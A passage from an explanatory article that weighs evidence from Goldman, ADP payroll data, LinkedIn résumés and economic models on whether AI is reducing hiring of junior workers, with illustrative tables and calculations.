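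Each additional standard deviation of substitution exposure also widened the wage gap between the age groups by about 3.3 percentage points. For example, if beginners in an occupation with average exposure earned 30% less than their experienced colleagues, beginners in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed would earn about 33% less.

Beginners' relative pay fell while their relative unemployment rose. Together, these findings suggest that employers wanted fewer beginners. If young people had merely lost interest in these occupations, employers would have had to offer beginners relatively higher pay to attract them. Neither finding shows whether AI was the reason.

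Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out people who have never worked, because the government's household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. If Peng's team used that survey, as seems likely, the gap covers only young people who have had a job, not graduates still looking for their first. A hiring freeze could therefore hurt beginners more than the figures show.

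Goldman's August report estimated that for every 10% of an occupation's exposure to AI, annual headcount growth in the United States was 0.1 percentage point lower for workers overall and more than 0.2 points lower for entry-level workers, according to City AM's *Goldman*. In Australia, the entry-level effect was more than 0.6 points. The US effect was therefore at least twice as large for entry-level workers as for workers overall, though still small.

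The unemployment rate of young technology workers has been a much less steady indicator. It rose by almost 3 percentage points among people aged 20 to 30 in tech-exposed occupations between the start of 2025 and August of that year. Briggs and Dong took this as support for reports that AI was making it harder for graduates to find tech jobs. By the June 2026 tracker, the rate for young tech workers was back in line with that of the broader tech workforce, but by December it was higher again.

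Given these reversals, the 2025 spike might have been partly noise in a small group. The December reading isn't strong evidence of harm either. Young workers usually have higher unemployment than older ones, so their rate would likely be above the tech average even without AI.

Goldman also found that, among people who lose their jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over fare worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is compatible with beginners suffering most from weak hiring, because a study of people who have lost jobs can't include anyone who never got one.

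## Why employers might cut junior hiring first

Goldman's figures on pay and unemployment suggest that employers want fewer beginners, but don't show why AI would cause this. Keum gave CBS News a partial explanation, saying that AI mainly reduces the hiring of juniors and that seniors are harder to replace.

The second remark doesn't fully explain the first. If seniors are hard to replace, a firm that wants fewer people will reduce its number of juniors, but it could do that by laying off the ones it already has. Keum's conclusion follows only if dismissing people is also expensive compared with not hiring them. Some economists add an argument about training, which would give firms a reason to turn away even beginners who can still do useful work.

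Keum has sometimes emphasized explanations other than replacement. In March 2026 he told the business news site Quartz that companies may need fewer employees to do the same work, according to Columbia Business School's *AI Is Already Hollowing out the White-Collar Economy* (2026). A month later he told Quartz that job losses often come from companies moving resources from other functions to AI, according to Columbia Business School's *AI Investment Is Driving Job Losses Through Budget Reallocation* (2026). The later explanation is close to Matos's and doesn't depend on seniors being hard to replace.

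### What beginners know

People who think juniors are easier to replace usually point to the kind of knowledge juniors have. Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, such as the syntax of a programming language or the rules for paying a claim. They have little tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations. Systems like ChatGPT learn mostly from text, so one would expect them to be better at tasks that rely on codified knowledge.

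In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this idea on American payroll records. They scored each occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the formal education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

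Both results fit the argument, but the one for beginners loses statistical significance when the economists control for the share of workers with a college degree, while the one for experienced workers remains significant. It's hard to know how much this weakens the finding about beginners. The codified score largely measures education, so controlling for education removes much of what the score was meant to capture. But without that control, the score would also reflect anything else that has gone wrong in the job market for graduates.

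The argument also works better for some jobs than for others.

Junior programmers are the best example. They fix small bugs, write tests and build features to someone else's specification. Programming languages have public documentation, and a computer can run the code to check whether it works. Senior programmers know things specific to the company, such as why it built its system in an unusual way and which harmless-looking changes would break billing. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic study put computer programmers' "observed exposure", a measure based on how people use AI, at 75%. That figure covers the whole occupation, so it doesn't show that the exposed work is the part beginners do.

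Insurance claims clerks do work that is at least as codified. They compare forms with policies, enter codes and calculate payments, and Goldman ranked the occupation among the most open to substitution. But a clerk with twenty years' experience spends much of the day on the same tasks as a new one. Experience helps with suspicious claims and distressed callers, but not much with the rest. The argument therefore predicts that AI threatens claims clerks of every age. If employers spare the older ones, the reason is probably the cost of dismissing them. Payroll data offer some support for this. In occupations where few workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in more and less exposed jobs diverged for workers up to age 30, and they suggest that experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates.

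Codified knowledge makes a beginner replaceable only when the work itself consists of handling information. A newly qualified nurse has spent years acquiring such knowledge and has passed a licensing exam on it, but isn't an obvious candidate for replacement, because a nurse also has to find a vein, turn a patient over and notice that someone looks worse than an hour ago. The premise therefore covers only beginners in desk jobs where experienced people do noticeably different work, rather than juniors in general.

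### Firing costs more than not hiring

Suppose a junior employee costs a firm $80,000 a year. Dismissing that person would cost $40,000: $20,000 in severance, and another $20,000 in disruption, lower morale and the loss of things only that employee knew. Now AI takes over some of the work, and what remains is worth $70,000 a year to the firm. (All these numbers are invented.)

If the firm expects the employee to stay another two years, keeping them loses $20,000 and dismissing them costs $40,000, so the firm keeps them. But if the employee resigns, the firm won't hire a replacement, because it would pay $80,000 a year for $70,000 of work. Dismissal makes sense only if the value of the work falls below $60,000 a year, so between $60,000 and $80,000 the firm neither dismisses the employee nor hires a replacement.

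Because of that range, a moderate change in technology can affect hiring while causing hardly any layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported that Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, suggested to Wall Street analysts in January 2026 that the bank could shrink its payroll without cutting jobs because "we can just make decisions not to hire".

In *License to Layoff?*, Keum and Meier (2023) argue that managers also lay off fewer people than they otherwise would because they dislike harming their employees. They tested this by studying increases in US states' unemployment benefits between 1977 and 2007, which made losing a job less harmful. Firms doing worse than their industry laid off 3.9% of their staff. When benefits rose by 10%, those firms laid off nearly 4.9%, about a quarter more. The increases had no effect on the same firms' capital investment, where no one's livelihood is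 at stake. This makes it less likely that the benefit increases merely coincided with bad times.

Keum said in Columbia Business School's *Could a more robust social safety net prove a boon to business?* that managers "get ulcers and even depression after implementing layoffs". Managers don't suffer this way over applicants they never interview.

The study supports only part of what Keum told CBS News, because it measures layoffs, not hiring, and its data end long before generative AI. It also found that managers are less reluctant to lay off workers when their firms are under pressure from shareholders or lenders. If AI spending strains a company's finances, its managers may therefore turn to layoffs rather than hiring cuts.

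Firing costs explain why a firm would cut staff by not hiring, but not why it would cut junior hiring first. They apply to seniors as well, and a senior's severance is usually larger. Only the argument about knowledge explains why beginners in particular would be affected.

### The value of waiting

CBS News reported that some companies are delaying recruitment because, unlike the firm in that example, they don't yet know what AI can do. Delaying can be sensible even when hiring looks profitable.

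A hypothetical firm is considering hiring a beginner for the next three years. Recruiting and initial training cost $20,000, which the firm can't recover. The beginner will bring in $40,000 a year more than they cost if AI turns out to be of limited use, but $20,000 a year less than they cost if it turns out to do most of the job. The firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and expects to know in a year which one is correct.

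| Decision | If AI is of limited use | If AI does most of the job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now, for three years | +$100,000 | −$80,000 | +$10,000 |
| Wait a year, then hire only if AI is of limited use | +$60,000 | $0 | +$30,000 |

Although hiring now makes money on average, the firm should still wait. Waiting gives up a year of the beginner's work but avoids the bad outcome. If the firm hired now and dismissed the beginner after a year because things had gone badly, the $40,000 dismissal cost would make its loss the same as if it had kept them.

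Uncertainty about AI gives firms more reason to postpone hiring juniors than seniors if juniors contribute little in their first year, so the firm loses little by waiting, or if their future usefulness is harder to predict. Both conditions seem likely in programming. Waiting is expensive when a senior hire would earn the firm a lot from the first month. But a firm that is unsure what AI will do to its whole business might postpone all hiring.

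### Who pays for training

Firms hire juniors both for the work they do and because they will become seniors. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that AI has cut the subsidy that paid for training them.

Junior employees subsidize their own training by doing routine work. Training them is risky for an employer because a competitor can offer them a better salary once they are trained. Economists call this the poaching problem and associate it with Gary Becker. Beginners can't easily pay for the training themselves, since no bank will accept future experience as collateral, but they can work for less than their work is worth. Luis Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year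 associate to review contracts. The fees cover the associate's salary and the cost of teaching them. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses those fees but still has to pay for the teaching.

Garicano and Rayo (2025) turned this into a model of apprenticeship in *Training in the Age of AI*. Their main result is that training survives if one ratio stays above Euler's number e, about 2.72. In a later version of the paper, that ratio is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

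It's an odd place for e to turn up, but a simplified version of the model shows where it comes from. Let a graduate produce X a year. An apprentice works unpaid and can leave at any time, and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. An apprentice who could already earn x a year elsewhere will stay only if graduating is worth at least as much. With s years of training left, the most the firm can have taught is therefore

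x = X × e^(−rs)

If the firm teaches faster than that, the apprentice leaves. When a graduate produces X a year and the discount rate is r, T years of the apprentice's work are worth T × X × e^(−rT) to the firm, discounted to the start of training. This value is largest when T = 1/r, so at a discount rate of 20% the firm trains people for five years. The apprentice starts out producing X/e, or 37% of what a graduate produces.

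Suppose AI can do, almost for free, the work of anyone who produces less than some amount *a*. If *a* is below X/e, nothing changes, because apprentices already start above that level. If *a* is higher, the firm has to teach more before it gets any useful work in return, and it has less knowledge left to exchange for that work. Training shortens to ln(X/a)/r years. If graduates produce twice what AI can match, training falls from five years to three and a half. If they produce only 25% more, it lasts about thirteen months, and the firm may decide not to offer it.

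AI can also push the ratio up by making trained people more productive. Kellogg Insight (2026) describes AI as raising both the ceiling and the floor of an apprenticeship. Rayo is worried about the floor: "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". Which effect is larger will differ between professions, and the ratio would be hard to measure in a real law firm. In the model, whether better AI is bad for trainees depends on whether it catches up with beginners faster than it helps experts.

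Poaching makes the problem worse. A firm that stops training juniors saves money now and can hope to hire seniors whom other firms have trained. If all firms reason this way, there will be too few seniors to hire. Each decision is sensible for the firm making it, so warnings about a future shortage may not change what firms do.

(AI isn't the only thing that could have lowered the return on training. A beginner who works from home has fewer chances to learn from colleagues, and Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that remote work predicts the relative decline in early-career hiring better than AI exposure does.)

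### A hiring freeze in a simple model

*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models juniors as both workers and future seniors. In the model, firms have a fixed number of tasks to complete, seniors complete more tasks than juniors, and new seniors come only from juniors who have learned on the job.

Here is an invented example that follows their rules. An economy has 1,000 tasks to complete each year. A senior completes 10 a year and a junior completes 5. Each year a fifth of each group leaves, and an eighth of the remaining juniors become seniors. If the economy starts with 50 seniors and 100 juniors, hiring 30 juniors a year keeps both groups the same size and gets all the tasks done. Then AI raises a senior's capacity from 10 tasks a year to 13.

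| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors hired that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| First year with AI | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Second year | 47 | 78 | 29 |
| Third year | 45 | 82 | 28 |
| Long run | 43 | 87 | 26 |

In the first year the seniors complete 650 tasks, which leaves exactly enough work for the 70 juniors who remain. The firms therefore lay nobody off and hire nobody new. In this example AI makes seniors faster without automating any junior work, but beginners bear the whole adjustment because they are the only people the firms had planned to hire.

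By the second year hiring has almost recovered, because firms are running short of people to promote. Friebel and colleagues call the people who happened to graduate in the first year a "lost cohort". With a bigger shock, firms can swing between too few juniors and too many before hiring stabilizes.

The model leaves out firing costs, so a larger jump in productivity would lead its firms to dismiss juniors as well, while real firms might keep them and freeze hiring for longer. The model's assumption that the number of tasks is fixed matters more, because the freeze would shrink or disappear if AI made the work cheaper and customers wanted more of it.

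### If AI helps beginners most

Several studies have found that AI raises the output of the least experienced workers most, which would seem to make them more attractive to employers.

The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson (who also worked on the payroll study), Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies based on each chat. Agents who had it resolved 14% more issues per hour on average (15% in the version published in 2025). Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained very little. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

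This complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. Support agents' work leaves a transcript of every conversation. The assistant had learned from these transcripts, including what the best agents did, and passed some of it on to newcomers. So seniors' know-how may be safe from AI only where it leaves no written record.

Firms might still hire fewer novices. In the example above, if AI raised a junior's capacity by 34%, from 5 tasks to 6.7, and left seniors' capacity unchanged, firms would need 75 juniors instead of 100 and would hire 5 that year instead of 30. The total number of tasks would have to grow by 17% to keep all 100 busy. Call centers are a cautionary example, since Goldman found that their employment had fallen far below trend.

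Junior hiring may not benefit even if AI helps juniors learn faster. Friebel and colleagues find that faster learning is the only kind of AI shock that permanently lowers the ratio of juniors to seniors, because firms need fewer trainees to replace the seniors who leave. If the share of juniors who qualify each year doubled in the example, the long-run ratio would fall from two juniors per senior to one.

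Later work has also raised doubts about whether people learn as much when they work with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help and some without. On a quiz afterward, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. It was a small study of a single session, and participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. But if the result holds in real jobs, a firm whose beginners use AI could get more work from them now but have less skilled senior staff later.

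### What would decide between the predictions

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do, which is the channel Keum describes. He said AI could replace 30% of about 26,000 such positions within five years. But in February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. IBM had rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. LaMoreaux also warned that firms that stop hiring beginners will run short of mid-level managers.

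IBM accepts that AI does the codified work and expects that beginners can start on the rest sooner. That's reasonable, but one employer's hiring target is weak evidence, and IBM sells AI products to companies whose staff may be nervous about them. Other executives also worry about where future senior staff will come from. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", as Friebel and colleagues recount.

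Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't should show who is right. Adopters should employ fewer juniors relative to seniors if AI replaces junior work, and more if it makes juniors better value for their pay.

The results so far conflict. The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum pointed to a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, in which entry-level headcount grew by 12% at the firms that invested most in AI (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). In another study, senior employment at firms adopting AI rose 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell 3% (Business Standard, *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles*, 2026). Researchers at Harvard and the business school INSEAD found that startups built around AI did 15% less entry-level hiring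 than other startups (Stan, *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, 2026).

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that is growing fast can afford more software and more graduates, so the 12% may reflect its growth. A founder who wants a small team of experts may adopt AI to suit that team.

A better test would extend the customer-support study's design. It would need firms or offices that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their performance, and it would track their junior hires, senior hires and output for several years. Output matters because the case for more junior hiring depends on output growing enough to absorb the extra productivity.

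Wage data already allow a rougher check of whether AI has made beginners more valuable. If it had, employers should be bidding up their pay. Goldman's wage figures suggest the opposite, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between AI exposure and the starting pay of young hires.

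## Whether young workers in AI-exposed jobs have fallen behind

If employers want fewer beginners for work that AI can do, employment of young people in those jobs should be falling relative to that of young people in other jobs. The largest test of this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, revised in August 2026. They report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

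The gap is large and has grown, but how much of it AI caused is much less certain. The economists list more reasons for doubt in the latest version than they did in 2025.

### How the study works

The data come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The economists follow a fixed set of those clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They also have records from a smaller set of firms going back to January 2018, which show what was happening before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

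The study needs this many records because any one occupation has few young workers. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month. The payroll sample included at least 250,000 workers of that age every month, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in their November 2025 version.

ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations. About 30% of the records have no title, and the economists fill in what they can from the same person's earlier or later records. Each occupation has an exposure score from earlier research, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate how susceptible the occupation's tasks were to automation by language models. The economists sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

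Plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed fifth, registered nurses in the middle, and lawyers and graphic designers in the second most exposed fifth. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. It also includes chief executives, whom few people expect AI to replace soon. (In ADP's records chief executives are the largest occupation in that group, ahead of customer service representatives, so the matching of titles to occupations can't be perfect.)

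Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the number of workers differs. In the sample used by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a set of charts that updates the study every month, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of the jobs in November 2022 and the least exposed fifth had 6.4%.

For the headline figure, the economists compare young workers in the two most exposed fifths with those in the other three. They repeat the comparison for five older age groups as a check, because a general downturn in the exposed occupations should have hurt experienced workers too.

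### What the 19% means

Imagine 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations in November 2022, and another 1,000 in less exposed ones. Applying the changes in the study gives these numbers:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

Had the exposed group kept pace, it would also have reached 1,100. It is 210 short, and

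210 ÷ 1,100 = 19%

Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 are a fall from the starting level and 100 are growth that never happened, so the 19% figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The workers counted at the two dates are also mostly different people, since nearly everyone in the first group had turned 26 by June 2026.

The comparison can also overstate the harm. If a graduate can't find an accounting job and takes a warehouse job instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the less exposed group, so the gap widens even though the graduate is working. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed jobs. But employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, so young workers did fall behind everyone else.

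### The six findings

AI has not caused widespread job losses that payroll data can detect. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, more slowly than in the sample as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample, so they could do badly without affecting the total much.

The 19% gap found by the study is specific to the young. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. People aged 26 to 30 fall in between, with an estimated gap of 5 to 7 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant.

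(Young women have done worse than young men. In the most exposed fifth, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found, their employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022, against 2.5% for young men. Women are also more likely to work in those occupations in the first place.)

Third, the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, on the same measure, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." ADP Research reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by 4.3% in the year to June 2026. The fall was smaller in the year to July, at 3%, wrote ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*. July was still the 34th month in a row of year-on-year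 decline.

The fourth finding bears most directly on Keum's claim because it concerns hiring. The economists count a hire when a worker newly appears on a firm's payroll and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They total each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount a year earlier. Since 2022, both rates have fallen at every age and exposure level. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so a rise in separations can't explain the gap. Young workers' hiring rates, however, fell more in exposed jobs after 2022.

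That is good evidence for reduced hiring, with two qualifications. The study doesn't split separations into quits and layoffs, so a drop in quits could have offset some extra layoffs. Firms also hire less when fewer people leave, because they have fewer positions to fill.

A general hiring slump could also hurt young workers in exposed jobs most, since many of these jobs require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. The economists reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

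Fifth, the decline depends on how people use AI. The economists used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the chatbot Claude by task and type of use. It classifies handing over a whole task, such as formatting a document, as automation, and asking for an explanation or working through several drafts with Claude as augmentation. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% slower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, with smaller effects at older ages. Augmentation had no clear effect on young workers, but workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations with more of it.

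This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, because it isn't obvious why high interest rates or remote work would hurt young people specifically in jobs where people hand whole tasks to a chatbot. But the index covers one company's users, who may not resemble employers. It lists general maintenance workers, along with nurses and chief executives, among the occupations with the most augmentation. For maintenance workers, that probably reflects what people ask Claude about repairs more than how AI has changed the job.

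Employers have adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base pay. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. This does not fit easily with Goldman's finding that beginners' relative pay has slipped in occupations where AI could replace workers. One possible reason for the difference is that the payroll figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

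### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

In news coverage, the study's headline figure rose from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the 19% comes from a different calculation.

| Version | Data through | Shortfall | Groups compared | Controls for each firm's overall hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed fifths | Yes |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most and least exposed fifths | Yes |
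| August 2026, earlier date | July 2025 | 15% | Top two fifths and bottom three | No |
| August 2026, headline | June 2026 | 19% | Top two fifths and bottom three | No |
| August 2026, original method | June 2026 | 5%, not statistically significant | Most and least exposed fifths | Yes |

The 13% in the first version, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, can be compared with the 16% in the second, and the 15% with the 19%. Figures from different pairs, such as the 15% and the 16%, aren't comparable even when they are close.

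(Both of the 2025 figures also look slightly too high. The November version gives its estimate as a fall of 15 log points, a unit economists use for ratios. That converts to 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%. The published 16% matches e^(0.15) − 1, which is how far the less exposed group is *ahead*. The August 2025 estimate was 11.7 log points, or 11%.)

The economists also now fill in missing job titles, which makes the decline steeper. In June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth was at 88% of its November 2022 level with that step and 92% without it. If the 15% comes from the 2025 version of the data, the new processing could explain some of the increase to 19%. But even in the reprocessed data, the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths rose from about 13 percentage points in 2024 to about 20 by mid-2026.

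The last row of the table is more troubling. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the filters of their first version to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The controls compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. Without them, if a struggling software company halved its hiring of young people in every kind of job, the cuts would look like an effect of AI exposure, because most of its young staff are in exposed occupations.

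They reply that the estimates are still in the same direction. With looser filters, which include smaller firms, the most exposed fifth shows a significant decline of about 7%. The second most exposed fifth shows a decline of 11% to 12% under either set of filters. This is a fair defense of the claim that something has happened to young workers within firms, but it is weaker support for exposure as the explanation. If exposure were the cause, the most exposed jobs should have declined the most, but within firms they declined less than the second most exposed fifth.

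### The decline that began before ChatGPT

Critics have also pointed out that young workers in exposed jobs were falling behind before generative AI was widely used. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure "did not meaningfully predict employment outcomes for young workers further back in time". The 2026 revision drops that claim.

In the longer set of data, employment of young workers held up much better early in the pandemic in exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home. By the middle of 2020, the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, relative to 2018 and 2019. It then lost about 30 points. The first 13, lost by November 2022, reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 left the group further behind the least exposed than it had been in 2018 and 2019.

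Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction after the pandemic should have ended once levels returned to normal, whereas this decline continued for more than three years. That is a good argument against attributing the whole gap to the pandemic.

On average, young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell behind no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. They lost 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or about 0.4 a month. The decline therefore doesn't show that the release changed anything. The end of the pandemic boom may have caused the earlier losses and AI the later ones, but a single slow change that began before ChatGPT would look much the same.

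In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded part of this point. With the broadest set of controls, declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. The 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes those earlier declines.

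### Education

Education made more difference than any other occupational characteristic the economists controlled for. Without controls, employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree reduced the gap to 9 points, which was only marginally significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same control reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which was not significant.

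The smaller estimate, which controls for education, is closer to the truth if the pandemic disrupted the schooling of recent graduates or employers have lost interest in graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI is best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

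The effects of AI exposure and education are hard to separate in the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where at most 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so a problem with graduates can't fully explain the decline. But where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made little difference.

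### Technology, interest rates and remote work

Lichtenberg reported that other critics blamed over-hiring by technology companies, and economists at Google blamed interest rates. The study addresses both explanations fairly well. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the 19-point difference in the 2021 sample, and leaving out technology firms reduces it to 17 points. Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates does not change the 18-point difference in the longer sample.

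The dispute over remote work is harder to resolve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records and found the opposite, that AI exposure predicted weak junior hiring better than remote work did. When both factors were included, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a junior share of new hires 1.5 percentage points lower in 2025, relative to 2019, and remote work no longer predicted a decline.

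They attribute the disagreement to the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and identified junior hires by role, while the ADP analysis used payrolls and age. Neither approach is clearly better, because a payroll record is more reliable than a profile that may be out of date, but age is a rough measure of whether someone is new to a job. Until someone runs both analyses on the same workers, the ADP result shows only that remote work can't explain the gap in ADP's own data.

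### Whether national surveys agree

Compared with American employers as a whole, the ADP clients in the study include too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. The main sample also includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, and their employment grew by 6.3%, about twice the national rate. If young people found AI-exposed jobs at new companies instead, this sample would miss those jobs while still counting the ones lost at existing firms. The economists got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that still excludes small startups that never use ADP.

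The American Community Survey, which is much larger than the monthly government survey, allows a direct comparison up to 2024. The figures below show how much faster or slower employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
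| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The margin of error for the survey's overall figure runs from about −6 to +1, so the figure is consistent with no gap but not with a 13-point gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the Census Bureau recently changed the weights that turn survey answers into population totals. Without the weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles to nearly 5 points, still well under half of ADP's. They also cite Tucker's Census Bureau study, whose raw figures by age and industry show a similar pattern. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), after adjustment, some of Tucker's trends may also predate ChatGPT.

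The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, the kind of desk work where the case for AI replacing beginners is strongest, so the large gap there is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one company's clients. For the rest of the economy, the sources disagree too much to support any single number, and the economists write that the magnitude "appears specific to the ADP sample". It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

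## Whether the change comes from fewer hires or more departures

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs could have fallen behind because employers hired fewer of them or because more of them quit or were laid off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring explains the gap, but their data cover only clients of ADP, a payroll company. Goldman's national estimate doesn't separate hires from departures. Most studies using résumés, government records or household surveys also find that fewer young people are getting into exposed jobs, with little sign that more are leaving.

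### Which data can tell hires from departures

If a study defines juniors by job title, their number changes as follows:

change in junior staff = hires − quits − layoffs − promotions

A firm whose junior staff falls from 100 to 90 may have hired ten fewer people, dismissed ten more or promoted ten more. The headcount is the same in each case, but only the drop in hiring would support Keum's view, and the promotions would be good news for juniors. (If a study defines juniors by age, workers leave the group by getting older instead of by being promoted.) To tell these cases apart, researchers need records that follow the same people or firms over time.

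| Kind of record | Hires | Layoffs as distinct from quits | Promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and other administrative records | Yes | Usually not | Rarely |
| Online résumés | Yes | No | Yes |
| Household surveys | Yes, for small samples | Partly | No |
| Unemployment insurance claims | No | Layoffs only | No |
| Job postings | Only an intention to hire | No | No |

Since no single source covers everything, much depends on whether they agree.

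### Firms that adopt generative AI

The most detailed breakdown of hires and departures is in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, a 2025 paper by the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger, revised in May 2026. It uses the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. Revelio Labs supplied the résumés and assigns each job a seniority level.

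The economists counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", meaning someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9% lower at adopters relative to the other firms, while adopters' senior employment had kept growing as before. The junior decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

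Hosseini and Lichtinger then split the decline into its parts:

| Juniors, per firm and quarter | Average before 2023 | Change at adopters relative to other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | 5.06 | −4.0 |
| Separations | 4.15 | −1.1 |
| Promotion rate | 0.82% | +0.03 percentage points |

Fewer juniors left the adopting firms, so departures can't explain the decline. On these figures, weaker hiring accounts for more than the whole net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter. Promotions hardly matter, since the increase comes to about one extra promotion a quarter for every 3,000 juniors.

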